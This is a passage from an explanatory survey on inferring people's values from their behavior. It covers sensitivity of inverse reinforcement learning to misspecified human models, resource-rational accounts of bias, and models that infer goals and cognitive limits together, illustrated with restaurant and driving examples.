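The noisy-rational model is therefore much safer than assuming perfect choice, but it can identify the best option and still rank the others wrongly. Suppose A, B and a third restaurant C are worth 3, 2 and 0 to someone who goes to A on 60% of days, to C on 25% because it is next to the bus stop, and to B on 15%. The observer correctly infers that A is best but ranks C above B. If A closes, an assistant using this ranking will order from C. Even the weaker guarantee, that the observer will identify the best option,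 doesn't cover the person drawn in by the smell at B, because they don't choose the best option most often.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose again that the person likes the food at A better by 1.39, but each lunch at B now comes with a scheme that costs 90 today and returns 100 next month. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the scheme is worth nothing to the person, who still goes to A on 80% of days. An observer who knows the terms of the scheme but assumes a factor of 0.88 values it at 88 − 90 = −2. That loss is larger than the 1.39 advantage for A implied by the person's choices, so the observer concludes that the food at B is better by 0.61. An error of only 0.01 in the discount factor would have the same effect if the sums were twice as large.

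The models also fail when the account of what each action leads to is wrong, for a similar reason. Large gains and losses that cancel at the true probabilities no longer cancel when the probabilities are slightly off.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct conclusions about a person's values, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (both rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite ways), where about 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. However small the error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed consequences of actions, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This matters in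 practice because published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

They also proved that tiny changes in observed behavior can almost reverse the inferred ranking. Someone who prefers A by 0.01 goes to A on 50.25% of days, and someone who prefers B by 0.01 goes to A on 49.75%. An observer whose record is off by half a percentage point can confuse the two. The distance measure counts this mistake as a complete reversal, although it would leave the person only 0.01 worse off per lunch.

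These are worst-case results, so one badly behaved pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer might do better by excluding such pairs in advance, but this works only if the person's real reward function isn't among those excluded.

### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they began with a similar negative result. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, one can construct, for any record of behavior, a hypothetical person who differs very slightly from the observer's model but whose values the observer gets badly wrong.

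Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer tries to infer whether they prefer low or high numbers. The person prefers low ones but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1, and the observer sees only one choice, 1. The interval is so narrow that it hardly changes the person's overall behavior, but the only observation falls inside it. They consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

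They then proved that, under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the person's true choice probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the situations the person gets into. If the bound applies, an observer who halves the divergence also halves the largest possible average squared error.

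The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards everywhere as the reward changes, and c is the minimum curvature. Roughly, as chocolate becomes more rewarding, a person who already prefers it must not switch back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks the condition, because going up is best when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

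Temptation can also violate the condition. However much the person in the lunch example prefers A, the smell keeps their chance of ending up at B above 60%. The logarithm of that chance therefore levels off as the preference for A grows, whereas the condition requires it to fall faster and faster. So the bound doesn't cover this quite ordinary bias.

Even when the condition holds, the bound can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derived a bound on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With five actions, rewards of at most 3, a true discount factor of 0.97 and an assumed one of 0.98, the bound is 500. The divergence between always taking one of the five actions and choosing among them at random is only 1.6.

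Their experiments had better results than these limits suggest. In three small grid worlds, simulated people could take a nearby reward of 1 or try to reach a distant reward of 3 by going past squares that would trap them. Some were shortsighted, and others underestimated how often they would slip off course. In each case, small errors in the model led to only small errors in the inferred value of the distant reward.

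The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players underestimated gravity and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the position of the pad from the imitated play. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the researchers changed the observer's model of the player from near-perfect play towards the imitated play.

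This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number, so there were no other parts of the reward function to trade off against it. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward function fits best, which is usually false. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward numbers. A reward function that favors A by 0.01 and one that favors B by 0.01 are very close by that measure, but they lead to opposite recommendations.

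### What a biased person can reveal

A person with a known bias can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan showed this in *Human irrationality* (2021) using simulated people, since nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They gave each simulated person a bias by changing one part of the standard planning calculation. The biases included shortsightedness, overoptimism, loss aversion and the belief that one can control chance events.

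Each simulated person had one of 64 possible reward functions and acted in 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. An observer who knew the person's bias watched up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to infer the reward function. For every bias except the one modeled on loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias let the observer learn more than from a rational person.

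Rational people with different values often do the same thing. A perfectly rational person eats at restaurant A every day whether they prefer it to restaurant B by 0.1 or by 10. A person whose choices are noisy occasionally eats at B, and how often they do so shows how strongly they prefer A.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their values were. Drivers who planned only 3 or 5 steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. The table converts the observer's average score into a typical probability for the true reward function, where guessing would give 25%. The last column comes from a second method, which looks for a single best-fitting reward function.

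| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward function | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

These results depend on the observer knowing the bias. When the observer assumed that the biased people were noisy-rational with β = 10, the inferences became much worse, and sometimes worse than ignoring the behavior. For example, a shortsighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer who assumes the person is noisy-rational concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them, while someone who hadn't watched would still be uncertain.

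A rough idea of the bias was often enough. An observer who misjudged the strength of a bias, or confused two kinds of shortsightedness, usually inferred values much more accurately than one who treated the person's errors as random noise. But each simulated person had only one bias. Real people have several at once, including some that nobody has described, so identifying the right type is harder than it was in the simulations.

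### Repairs that keep the noisy-rational form

A more modest approach is to keep the noisy-rational formula and measure β instead of assuming it is 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) does this separately for each kind of feedback a person might give a robot. People can demonstrate a task, compare two attempts at it, or stop the robot partway, and they may be much more reliable at one of these than another. The researchers told each person which reward to pursue, collected feedback, and chose the β that made the feedback most probable.

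The result that a wrong β still ranks policies correctly assumes unlimited data of one kind. With little data, β controls how quickly the observer becomes confident. If a person's choice is worth 2 less to them than the best option, the probability of that choice under their true reward function is at most exp(−2β). That is 14% at β = 1 but only 0.005% at β = 5, so an observer who overestimates β may rule out the true reward function after one mistake. Ghosal and colleagues found that underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. When an observer combines several kinds of feedback, β also determines how much weight each kind gets. Using one value for all of them can give clumsy demonstrations as much weight as careful comparisons.

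Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. It improved inferences about simulated people who were shortsighted or who judged an experience by its most intense moment, but not about those who were overoptimistic. Even where it helped, an observer with the correct model of the bias often did much better. For extremely shortsighted people, the fitted model described the behavior well but estimated the rewards poorly, because many other reward functions described the behavior equally well.

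Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and made comparisons, which were easier. Fitting β improved what the observer learned from the demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, where people were already close to optimal. Fitting β helped most when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The study was small, and the participants were pursuing rewards the researchers had assigned. Measuring β for someone's own values is harder because nobody knows in advance which choices are mistakes.

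*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposed letting β depend on the situation, and researchers who train language models have let it vary from one comparison to the next. An observer can then treat a person as careful after a calm morning and careless after a stressful one. But as long as β is positive, the best option is still the most likely choice in every situation, so the model can't describe someone who usually gives in to temptation. Allowing β to be negative would fix this, but it would make it impossible to tell from behavior whether the person likes or dislikes what they choose.

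Another repair drops the assumption that a person's errors are independent of each other. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) starts with a probability for each whole policy instead of each separate action. If a person makes an odd choice, the model predicts similar choices from them later, so it can adapt to their habits within a single episode. Laidlaw and Dragan report that it matched models trained to imitate people, both in predicting people's behavior and in supporting collaboration with them, while using far less data.

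Linking errors in this way could also make an observer of lunches more cautious. Suppose someone goes to B five days in a row, and the observer is weighing whether the person prefers B by 1.39 or prefers A by the same amount. If slips are independent, the odds in favor of B are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If a person who slips once always slips the same way, the five visits count as one piece of evidence, and the odds are only 4 to 1. This would keep the observer from becoming too confident, but more visits of the same kind would not reveal whether the person likes B or keeps repeating the same slip.

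Other researchers have tried to avoid specifying the bias in advance. By 2019, some were learning the behavior model from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skips the behavior model and trains a neural network to infer rewards directly from behavior, using examples where the rewards are known. The method can learn from very poor demonstrations, provided the people it is later used on make the same kinds of mistakes as the people in the examples.

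## Resource-rational models of thinking under limits

An observer could use a theory to predict which mistakes people will make in a new situation, instead of learning their mistakes from examples. Ho and Griffiths explain why older theories don't do this well. The assumption that people always choose the best option can be applied to any situation, but it is false. Psychologists' list of biases is more accurate, but each bias applies only in particular situations, and it is hard to know which will dominate in a new one.

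Resource-rational models are an attempt to get both generality and accuracy. They treat a person as making the best use of limited time, attention, memory and computation, so they predict a bias wherever avoiding it would cost more than it is worth. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental process as the one that maximizes

expected value of the result − expected cognitive cost

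among the processes that the mind can run. For example, the mind might be able to count and to recall memories but not to apply Bayes' theorem. Thinking is costly because time and attention spent on one decision are not available for the next. Lewis, Howes and Singh in 2014, and Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum in 2015, made similar proposals under the name "computational rationality".

Suppose that, for the person who checks restaurant B's daily menu two days in five, lunch at B is worth 1 more than lunch at A on half of all days and 1 less on the other half. Checking the menu gains 1 on half of the days, so it is worth 0.5 on average. If the effort of checking is as bad as losing 0.3 on a quiet day and 0.7 on a busy one, the person should check on quiet days and go straight to A on busy ones. With two quiet days in five, the person eats at B one day in five, which gives the 80/20 split.

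Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good processes for most decisions, so they don't assume that people do this calculation in their heads, which would take effort too. They think these processes are often simple rules. For instance, a person who wants to win at least $5 may look at two of seven gambles, see that every payoff of the second is above $5, and take it without looking at the rest. Caplin and colleagues showed in 2011 that a rule of this kind is best for certain problems in which getting information takes time or effort.

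To build such a model, researchers describe the problem a person faces, guess which processes the mind could use and how much time and effort each one takes, and work out which process is best. They then compare the model's predictions with behavior. If the fit is poor, they revise their guesses and try again, which is the step critics object to most.

### Deciding from a few mental samples

People tend to choose an option about as often as they think it is right, a habit called probability matching. In 2014, Vul and colleagues explained this habit by supposing that people decide after imagining only a few possibilities.

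Suppose a person thinks there is a 70% chance that A is the better place for lunch today. They imagine one lunch hour, sampled from their beliefs, and go wherever turns out better in it. They will pick A 70% of the time and, by their own beliefs, be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Imagining three lunch hours and following the majority would raise this to 61%, and imagining a great many would raise it to 70%. If being right is worth 1, one sample is best when the effort of drawing each sample is equivalent to a loss of between about 0.017 and 0.08. If the effort is smaller, more samples are worth drawing, and if it is larger, the person does better to toss a coin.

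Vul and colleagues asked how many samples people should draw before each decision to earn the most over a series of decisions, when both thinking and acting take time. Lieder and Griffiths report that Vul and colleagues found a single sample is best if carrying out the action takes at most three times as long as imagining it. The best number of samples rises with the stakes. This agrees with experiments in which people moved from choosing each option in proportion to its probability towards always choosing the most likely one as the payments increased.

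The same idea may explain why irrelevant numbers influence people's estimates. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, seeing a number come up on a roulette wheel affected people's estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, describes a model in which people start from such a number, consider random adjustments to it, and keep those that make the estimate seem more plausible. Each adjustment improves the estimate on average but takes effort, so people stop early and remain too close to where they started. The model predicts a smaller bias when people are paid for accuracy or know the subject well, and a larger one when they are busy or rushed, which is what experimenters have found.

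Sampling changes what a choice reveals about values. Someone who decides from a single sample goes to A 80% of the time if A comes out better in 80% of the lunch hours they might imagine, regardless of how much better it is. A noisy-rational observer with β = 1 would therefore infer a reward gap of 1.39 whether A is usually better by 0.1 or by 10. The observer could learn more by watching how the person decides when the stakes are higher, because a person with more to lose should think for longer.

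### Paying for information

The theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims developed in the 2000s, models the effort of taking in information instead of the effort of each step of thought. People may fail to use information they could easily look up, because attending to it takes effort. For example, consumers may not become more frugal as their bank balance drops, even though they could check it at any time.

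In the version that Matějka and McKay applied to choices between options in 2015, a person maximizes

average value − λ × information

where λ is the price of information. The amount of information is the average, over situations and choices, of

ln( P(a | state) / P(a) )

Here P(a | state) is how often the person picks option a in a given situation, and P(a) is how often they pick it overall. A person who behaves the same way in every situation pays nothing, because they never need to find out which situation they are in. The more their behavior varies with the situation, the more they pay. The best policy turns out to be

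P(a | state) ∝ P(a) · exp(value(a, state) / λ)

This is the noisy-rational formula with 1/λ in place of β and one extra factor, P(a), which acts like a habit. Icard points out that this factor makes people more likely to repeat what they usually do, even when it looks like the worse option. If the person chooses all the options equally often overall, the factor cancels and the formula reduces to the noisy-rational model.

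The habit term can reverse the conclusion an observer draws from the lunches. With two options, the formula becomes

ln(odds of A now) = ln(odds of A overall) + (value(A) − value(B)) / λ

Suppose a person goes to A 90% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time on days when B serves a special dish. On those days, ln 4 = ln 9 + gap/λ, where the gap is A's value minus B's. If λ = 1, the gap is −0.81, so B is the better place on those days, even though the person still usually goes to A. If B serves the dish one day in four, the person must go to A on about 93% of other days for the overall figure to be 90%.

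| | Days with the dish | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lunches at A | 80% | 93% |
| Noisy-rational reading (β = 1) | A better by 1.39 | A better by 2.64 |
| Rational-inattention reading (λ = 1) | B better by 0.81 | A better by 0.44 |

Someone who prefers B on those days may still go there only one time in five, because finding out every day whether the dish is on would raise the value of the average lunch by only 0.20, less than the 0.56 the model subtracts for the attention required at the assumed rate. An assistant that can see the menu doesn't need to spend that attention. If the rational-inattention reading is right, it should order from B whenever the dish is on. An assistant that relied on the noisy-rational reading would always order from A.

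Both readings fit these choices perfectly, but their predictions differ if B changes how often it serves the dish. If B served it one day in three and the person got used to the new schedule, the rational-inattention model predicts that they would go to A on only 40% of dish days, down from 80%, because the dish would now be common enough to be worth looking out for. The noisy-rational model predicts no change, because the two lunches are worth the same as before on each kind of day.

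Adding a restaurant could also distinguish the models. In the noisy-rational model, a new option can only make the existing ones less likely to be chosen. Matějka and McKay showed that under rational inattention, a new option can raise the chance of choosing an existing one. For instance, a new restaurant that is sometimes excellent might give the person a reason to start reading menus, and they might then notice B's dish more often.

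### Simplified pictures of a task

People also save effort by planning with a simplified picture of a task, called a construal, that leaves some things out. Ho and colleagues (2022) proposed a model of this called value-guided construal. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who wants to pass a slow car when another car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the side of the road. The driver needs to think about the first two cars but can safely ignore the parked one.

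In this model a person chooses a set of objects to think about and then makes the best plan for a world that contains only those objects. The value of the picture is

value of following the plan in the real world − number of objects in the picture

Suppose a safe pass is worth 10, a crash is worth −100, and a driver who overlooks the car in the passing lane has a 20% chance of hitting it. If the driver pictures only the slow car, the resulting plan is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, or −13 after subtracting 1 for the object in the picture. Adding the car in the passing lane gives 10 − 2 = 8, and then adding the parked car gives 10 − 3 = 7. In Banerjee and colleagues' version, people choose pictures by an exponential rule like the one in the noisy-rational model, so a driver choosing among these three would ignore the parked car 73% of the time.

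Usefulness isn't the only thing that determines what people pay attention to, so Banerjee and colleagues added a term for habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice on the road, while someone from southern California may not. The researchers simulated drivers on a small grid who gained 100 points for reaching a goal and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. Cars that drove onto ice slipped sideways 40% of the time. Drivers with unlimited attention steered around both patches of ice. Drivers with a moderate tendency to ignore ice drove over one patch, and drivers with a strong tendency drove over both and risked hitting the parked cars.

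All of these drivers had the same reward function. An observer who assumed they had noticed the ice would conclude that some of them cared less about crashing. Similarly, someone whose mental model of the neighborhood omits a new restaurant will never eat there, however much they would like the food.

Ho and colleagues mainly studied simple tasks in which experimenters could control what people saw. Driving simulations show that the model can be applied more widely, but they don't show that real drivers follow it.

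### Whether the costs are free choices

Critics accused Bayesian modelers of choosing priors and utilities to fit the data. A resource-rational modeler also has to choose how heavily to penalize thinking and which processes the mind can run. Icard calls the risk of triviality the most formidable challenge to any method of this kind, because every behavior is optimal under some analysis. For instance, a modeler could assign a very large penalty to every mental process except the one the person used. This would be a new version of Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect maximizer, in which the modeler invents the penalties instead of the rewards.

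Icard answers that modelers usually measure a resource, such as time or the number of mental steps, and multiply it by a single conversion factor. They may fit this factor to the data, but they must use the same one for every process. Suppose a person spends five minutes checking a menu for an expected gain of 0.5. If this is optimal, a minute of their time is worth at most 0.1. If the same person won't spend two minutes comparing routes for the same expected gain, a minute must be worth at least 0.25. No single conversion factor fits both decisions, so the model is wrong.

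This is a real constraint, but a modeler can escape it by saying that comparing routes uses memory as well as time. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that modelers can count anything as a limit. The limited resource is time in models of decisions, storage in models of memory, and the number of variables in models of reasoning. They warn that this freedom could lead to the same just-so stories that Bowers and Davis found in Bayesian models. They propose using one limit everywhere, the amount of information the mind can carry from one stage to the next.

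Even Lewis and Howes, who had proposed a very similar method in 2009, say in their commentary that freedom to specify the costs may reduce the approach's benefits. Haas and Klein add that mental processes compete for the same resources. Remembering a three-digit number and doing simple arithmetic are each easy, but doing both at once is hard. A researcher who studies one task at a time can't work out how useful a resource would be elsewhere, and so has to treat its value as a free parameter.

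The values we infer depend strongly on which resource we assume is limited. Suppose again that someone goes to A on 80% of the days when B serves its dish. If they decide from a single mental sample, A is probably better on those days by some unknown amount. If gathering information takes effort and they go to A 90% of the time overall, B is better on those days. If they leave the dish out when they think about their options, we can't infer from their choices how much they would like it.

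Dobromir Rahnev, one of the researchers who ran the experiments on confidence, makes the most thorough case in the commentaries against treating a good fit as evidence that people are rational. Rahnev argues that for most laboratory tasks, it isn't hard to find some set of limits that makes behavior look close to optimal. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities an experimenter tells them. They may be making optimal decisions with a distorted sense of the probabilities, or poor decisions with a less distorted one. A model that includes distorted probabilities could fit their behavior either way.

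Rahnev also points out that laboratory tasks are much simpler than everyday life, so doing well on them would not show that people are rational elsewhere. Working out the optimal process would require describing every environment that a person and their ancestors have lived in. Rahnev still finds the approach useful, because knowing people's limits helps explain their behavior even when it isn't optimal. Similarly, knowing how quickly a runner's muscles tire helps explain why they don't sprint for 1,000 meters, even if their pace isn't ideal.

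Lieder and Griffiths themselves say that resource rationality is a method for building models and that people's mental processes are unlikely to be perfectly resource-rational. This answers some of Rahnev's complaints, but it also removes the main reason for using the models to infer values. If people only roughly optimize, an observer needs to know in which direction they deviate from the optimum.

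### Tests with the limits fixed beforehand

The best reply to the charge of fitting after the fact is to fix the limits from other evidence and then predict behavior. Icard describes one such experiment, published by Lewis and colleagues in 2013. People saw rows of six four-letter strings and had to say whether all six were words. The researchers took the delays in the eye and hand from earlier studies. The two remaining unknown numbers were how much evidence a person needs before looking at the next string and how much they need before answering.

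Lewis and colleagues calculated which values of these two numbers would earn the most under three payment schemes, rather than fitting them to people's behavior. The schemes rewarded speed and penalized mistakes in different proportions. The predictions matched people's behavior closely under all three. People looked at each string for longer when mistakes were penalized more heavily, and they spent less time on familiar words. Models without the physical delays fitted worse, so the limits accounted for part of the fit.

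This is good evidence that people adapt to their limits when they move their eyes, but weaker evidence that they do so when choosing where to eat or whether to take a job, because nobody has measured the limits on those choices independently. In another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Dimov says that progress in measuring mental limits has been slow because even simple behavior involves most of the mind. A slow answer, for example, might reflect poor memory, poor eyesight or a wish to be careful.

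Another kind of test uses the theory to predict a mental process that nobody has described before. Lieder and colleagues did this in 2017 with choices between bets whose payoffs were hidden until people clicked to uncover them one at a time. A computer searched for the best strategy and found a new one for cases where the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the others. The strategy is to uncover each bet's payoff for only the most likely outcome, and to take the first bet where that payoff is high enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy in the cases where it was optimal. This is the sort of new prediction that Bowers and Davis had asked Bayesians to make.

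Some comparisons have found that people fall short of the resource-rational optimum, so researchers at least don't always adjust the assumed penalty for thinking until behavior looks optimal. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, and matched the optimal strategy on only about 55% of steps. In simple perceptual tasks, people gather more evidence before deciding than they should, contrary to the common view that they think too little.

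Measuring each person's mental effort is harder. In *Measuring the costs of planning*, Felso, Jain and Lieder used behavior to estimate how much effort different people needed to think about the future. They suggest that needing more effort may be associated with neglecting long-term consequences. But the estimate comes from how people plan, so their neglect of the future is part of the evidence for it. A stronger test would use the estimate to predict what the same person does in a different task.

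### Errors that limits don't seem to explain

Davis and Marcus, who criticized Bayesian models in 2013, doubt that scarce mental resources explain much of people's foolish behavior. Their commentary on Lieder and Griffiths mentions drunk drivers, parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord, and people who have died taking selfies. A moment's thought would have taken very little effort compared with what was at stake. A defender could reply that a rule may be efficient on average and still occasionally fail disastrously. That may explain the parachutists, but it is less convincing for drunk drivers, who have usually had plenty of warning.

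Mandelbaum and colleagues raise a harder problem in the same set of commentaries. Limited time or attention should make people respond too weakly to evidence, but sometimes people move in the wrong direction. In one study, believers who accepted new evidence against Jesus's divinity came to believe in his divinity more strongly. In another, people lifted a 250-gram box, then lifted it together with two 30-gram boxes. They reported that the first box felt heavier alone than all three did together.

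Saving effort seems unlikely to explain either result. The believers' response makes more sense if they wanted to protect a belief central to their identity. If so, an observer who attributed their response to limited attention would miss something they valued.

### Whose goals the mind serves

Armstrong and Mindermann object instead that the approach equates human goals with evolution's goals. Evolution favored ancestors who left many descendants, but most people want other things as well, and many use contraception. If evolution shaped how people think, their thinking may efficiently serve goals they don't have.

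The objection is too strong, because the formula doesn't require its values to be evolution's. Icard lists five things the values could represent: reproductive success, pleasure, the preferences a person's choices reveal, what is objectively good, or a goal set by an experimenter. The reading experiment is also evidence against the objection, because people adjusted how long they looked at each string to suit a payment scheme the researchers had made up. Evolution may have given people the ability to adjust, but it can't have prepared them for that scheme.

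A weaker version of the objection still holds. We expect the mind to be efficient because some process made it so, and that process also determined what the mind is efficient at. Learning, just like evolution, can make the mind efficient at something other than what the person values. A person whose colleagues praise them for working through lunch may learn a very efficient habit of skipping it, even if they would rather eat.

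Consider the person drawn in by the smell from B's kitchen on 60% of days. Following the smell of rich food takes almost no thought, and for most of human history it was probably a good way to get enough calories. If the person wants calories, they are choosing well and need no help. If they want to eat lightly, either they are making a mistake on most days or resisting the smell takes more effort than a light lunch is worth to them. Experiments could measure that effort, for example by paying the person to walk past B, but they could not settle whether an assistant should treat getting calories or eating lightly as what the person values.

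## Inferring goals and mental limits together

A resource-rational model predicts behavior from what a person values and how limited their thinking is. An observer who has only the behavior can run such a model backward, by updating the probability of each combination of values and limits:

P(reward, limit | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | reward, limit) × P(reward, limit)

The observer can't see what the person is thinking. Someone who walks past a good restaurant may not have planned that far ahead, may have left it out of their mental picture of the street, or may have forgotten it. The observer therefore calculates how probable the behavior is given each possible train of thought, then averages these probabilities, weighted by how likely each train of thought is.

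Researchers have done this for limits on planning, attention and memory. In simulations they recovered the limits well, but they had usually told the observer what the simulated person wanted.

### How far ahead a person plans

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out but not longer, it goes to the blue one. The noisy-rational model can't explain the switch, because in that model choices depend only on the true values of the options, which haven't changed. A model in which the agent stops searching after a certain number of steps can explain it. An observer who knew the agent's limit could help by telling it which way to turn at the start.

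Jacob and colleagues call this limit an inference budget. It can vary from one decision to the next, so the likelihood adds up over budgets:

P(action | reward) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | reward, budget)

Suppose a person looks either one corner ahead or three, with equal probability. If they want to eat at A, they take a certain turn 90% of the time when they look three corners ahead, but only 50% of the time when they look one ahead and can't see where the turn leads. If they want to eat at B, the figures are 10% and 50%. Overall, someone who wants A takes the turn 70% of the time and someone who wants B takes it 30% of the time, so seeing the turn gives odds of 7 to 3 in favor of A. An observer who assumed everyone looks three corners ahead would calculate odds of 9 to 1.

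Running a planner separately for every possible budget would be slow. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. A search 20 moves deep has already produced answers at depths of one, two and five moves, so a single run gives predictions for all the smaller budgets too.

In their first test, both the rewards and the budgets were unknown. They simulated five agents, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 moves, in mazes with five exits. The observer saw the agents' routes and knew the formula they used to judge a position from the distances and rewards of the exits. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly. In new positions, the fitted model predicted the next move correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a noisy-rational model. The noisy-rational model is a weak baseline, because guessing among the four directions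 would be right 25% of the time.

Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. Some errors would occur even with the right rewards, because the simulated agents chose their moves partly at random. The test is good evidence that an agent's routes can reveal how far ahead it plans, even when its rewards are also unknown, but weak evidence that they reveal the rewards.

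The other tests used recordings of people. In a communication game, a speaker saw three color patches and had to describe one so that a listener could pick it out. The budget here is the number of times the players reason about each other. A speaker who takes words literally might call a patch "purple", while one who thinks about the listener notices that another patch could also be called purple and says "blue". The observer knew that both players wanted the listener to pick the right patch, and had to infer only which color the speaker meant and how much reasoning they had done.

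The data covered 46,994 rounds from 948 games. In the fitted models, speakers reasoned about the listener only in the hardest rounds, and the weakest players never did. These patterns are plausible, but inferring budgets hardly helped identify the intended color. With separate budgets for each level of skill, the model was right 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for a noisy-rational version and 83.3% for a listener that took every description literally. With separate budgets for each level of difficulty, it was right only 82.7% of the time.

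For chess, Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win. They first learned from about 6 million moves how good each position is for a player, then held those values fixed and inferred budgets from a smaller set of games. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, for people facing stronger opponents, and in games with longer time limits. Nothing in the model required this pattern. It agrees with earlier studies, which, according to MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, found that players think for less time about simple moves and that stronger players plan for longer in challenging matches. Predictions again improved only slightly. The model predicted 44.2% of moves with a budget for each level of player, 43.6% with one budget for everyone, and 42.1% with no planning.

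### What a person leaves out

Banerjee and colleagues ran their model of simplified pictures backward to infer what drivers tend to overlook. The observer sees the drive but not the driver's picture of the road, so the likelihood adds up over pictures:

P(drive | biases) = Σ P(picture | biases) × P(drive | picture)

The last term is the product of the probabilities of all the moves in the drive. A drive straight across ice is far more probable if the picture left out the ice, so seeing one is evidence of a bias against noticing ice. The observer then looks for the bias strengths that make all the recorded drives most probable. The observer already knows how much the driver values reaching the goal and avoiding each kind of collision.

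Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases for or against noticing ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 drives across 25 road layouts. The observer recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but was much less accurate about parked cars. The bias about parked cars was more consequential than the one about cones, because hitting a cone lost a driver 10 points, while hitting a parked car lost 100 and ended the drive.

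This happens because high stakes can outweigh a bias. Suppose that noticing a parked car improves the expected result of a drive by 60 points, noticing a cone improves it by 6, and noticing either takes 1 point's worth of effort. For a driver with a bias of 20 against noticing things, the car scores 60 − 1 − 20 = 39. For a driver with a bias of 20 in favor, it scores 79. Under the model's exponential rule, both drivers notice the car practically every time, so they drive alike. The cone scores −15 for the first driver, who almost never notices it, and 25 for the second, who almost always does. A bias does no harm on these roads if it never changes what a driver notices, but the observer couldn't predict what the same driver would overlook on roads where parked cars mattered less.

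The researchers also asked whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain the same behavior by attributing it to the driver's preferences. They simulated 100 drives by a driver who tended to overlook ice, then fitted a model of a driver who sees everything. They gave this model the true rewards and fitted a bonus for driving on ice, a separate bonus for ice between two cones, and the driver's noise and discount factor. The best fit was still poor. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also drove mostly over the first of two icy patches between the cones, whereas the original driver had used both about equally.

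Banerjee and colleagues chose this layout to show that such a failure is possible, so we can't use it to estimate how common the failure is. It does show an advantage of observing detailed behavior over just counting lunches, because a whole drive has many details, and assuming a false taste for ice didn't reproduce them.

Their last experiment used ten recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The surrounding vehicles moved as they had in the recordings, but the 215 drivers under study were simulated. Each driver paid attention to one other vehicle per drive, and the choice of vehicle depended partly on biases about its direction and the risk of a collision. The observer recovered these biases reliably from 80 drives per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. That amount is practical to collect, but nobody has yet tested the method on a person's driving. The model also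 assumes that a driver's picture of the road stays fixed during a drive, whereas a real driver would update it.

### What a person has forgotten

A person looking for their phone may search several unlikely places because they have forgotten where they last used it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people like this as acting almost optimally on faulty memories.

The simulated person starts in the hallway of a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which of two arms at the top holds a reward, so the person has to look at the object, remember it and walk to the matching arm. At every step, the person loses each memory of the object with probability θ. With θ = 0, they take one look and walk to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, they look for longer to store more memories of the object. With θ = 0.7, they forget on the way and go back to check. With θ = 1,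 they guess without looking.

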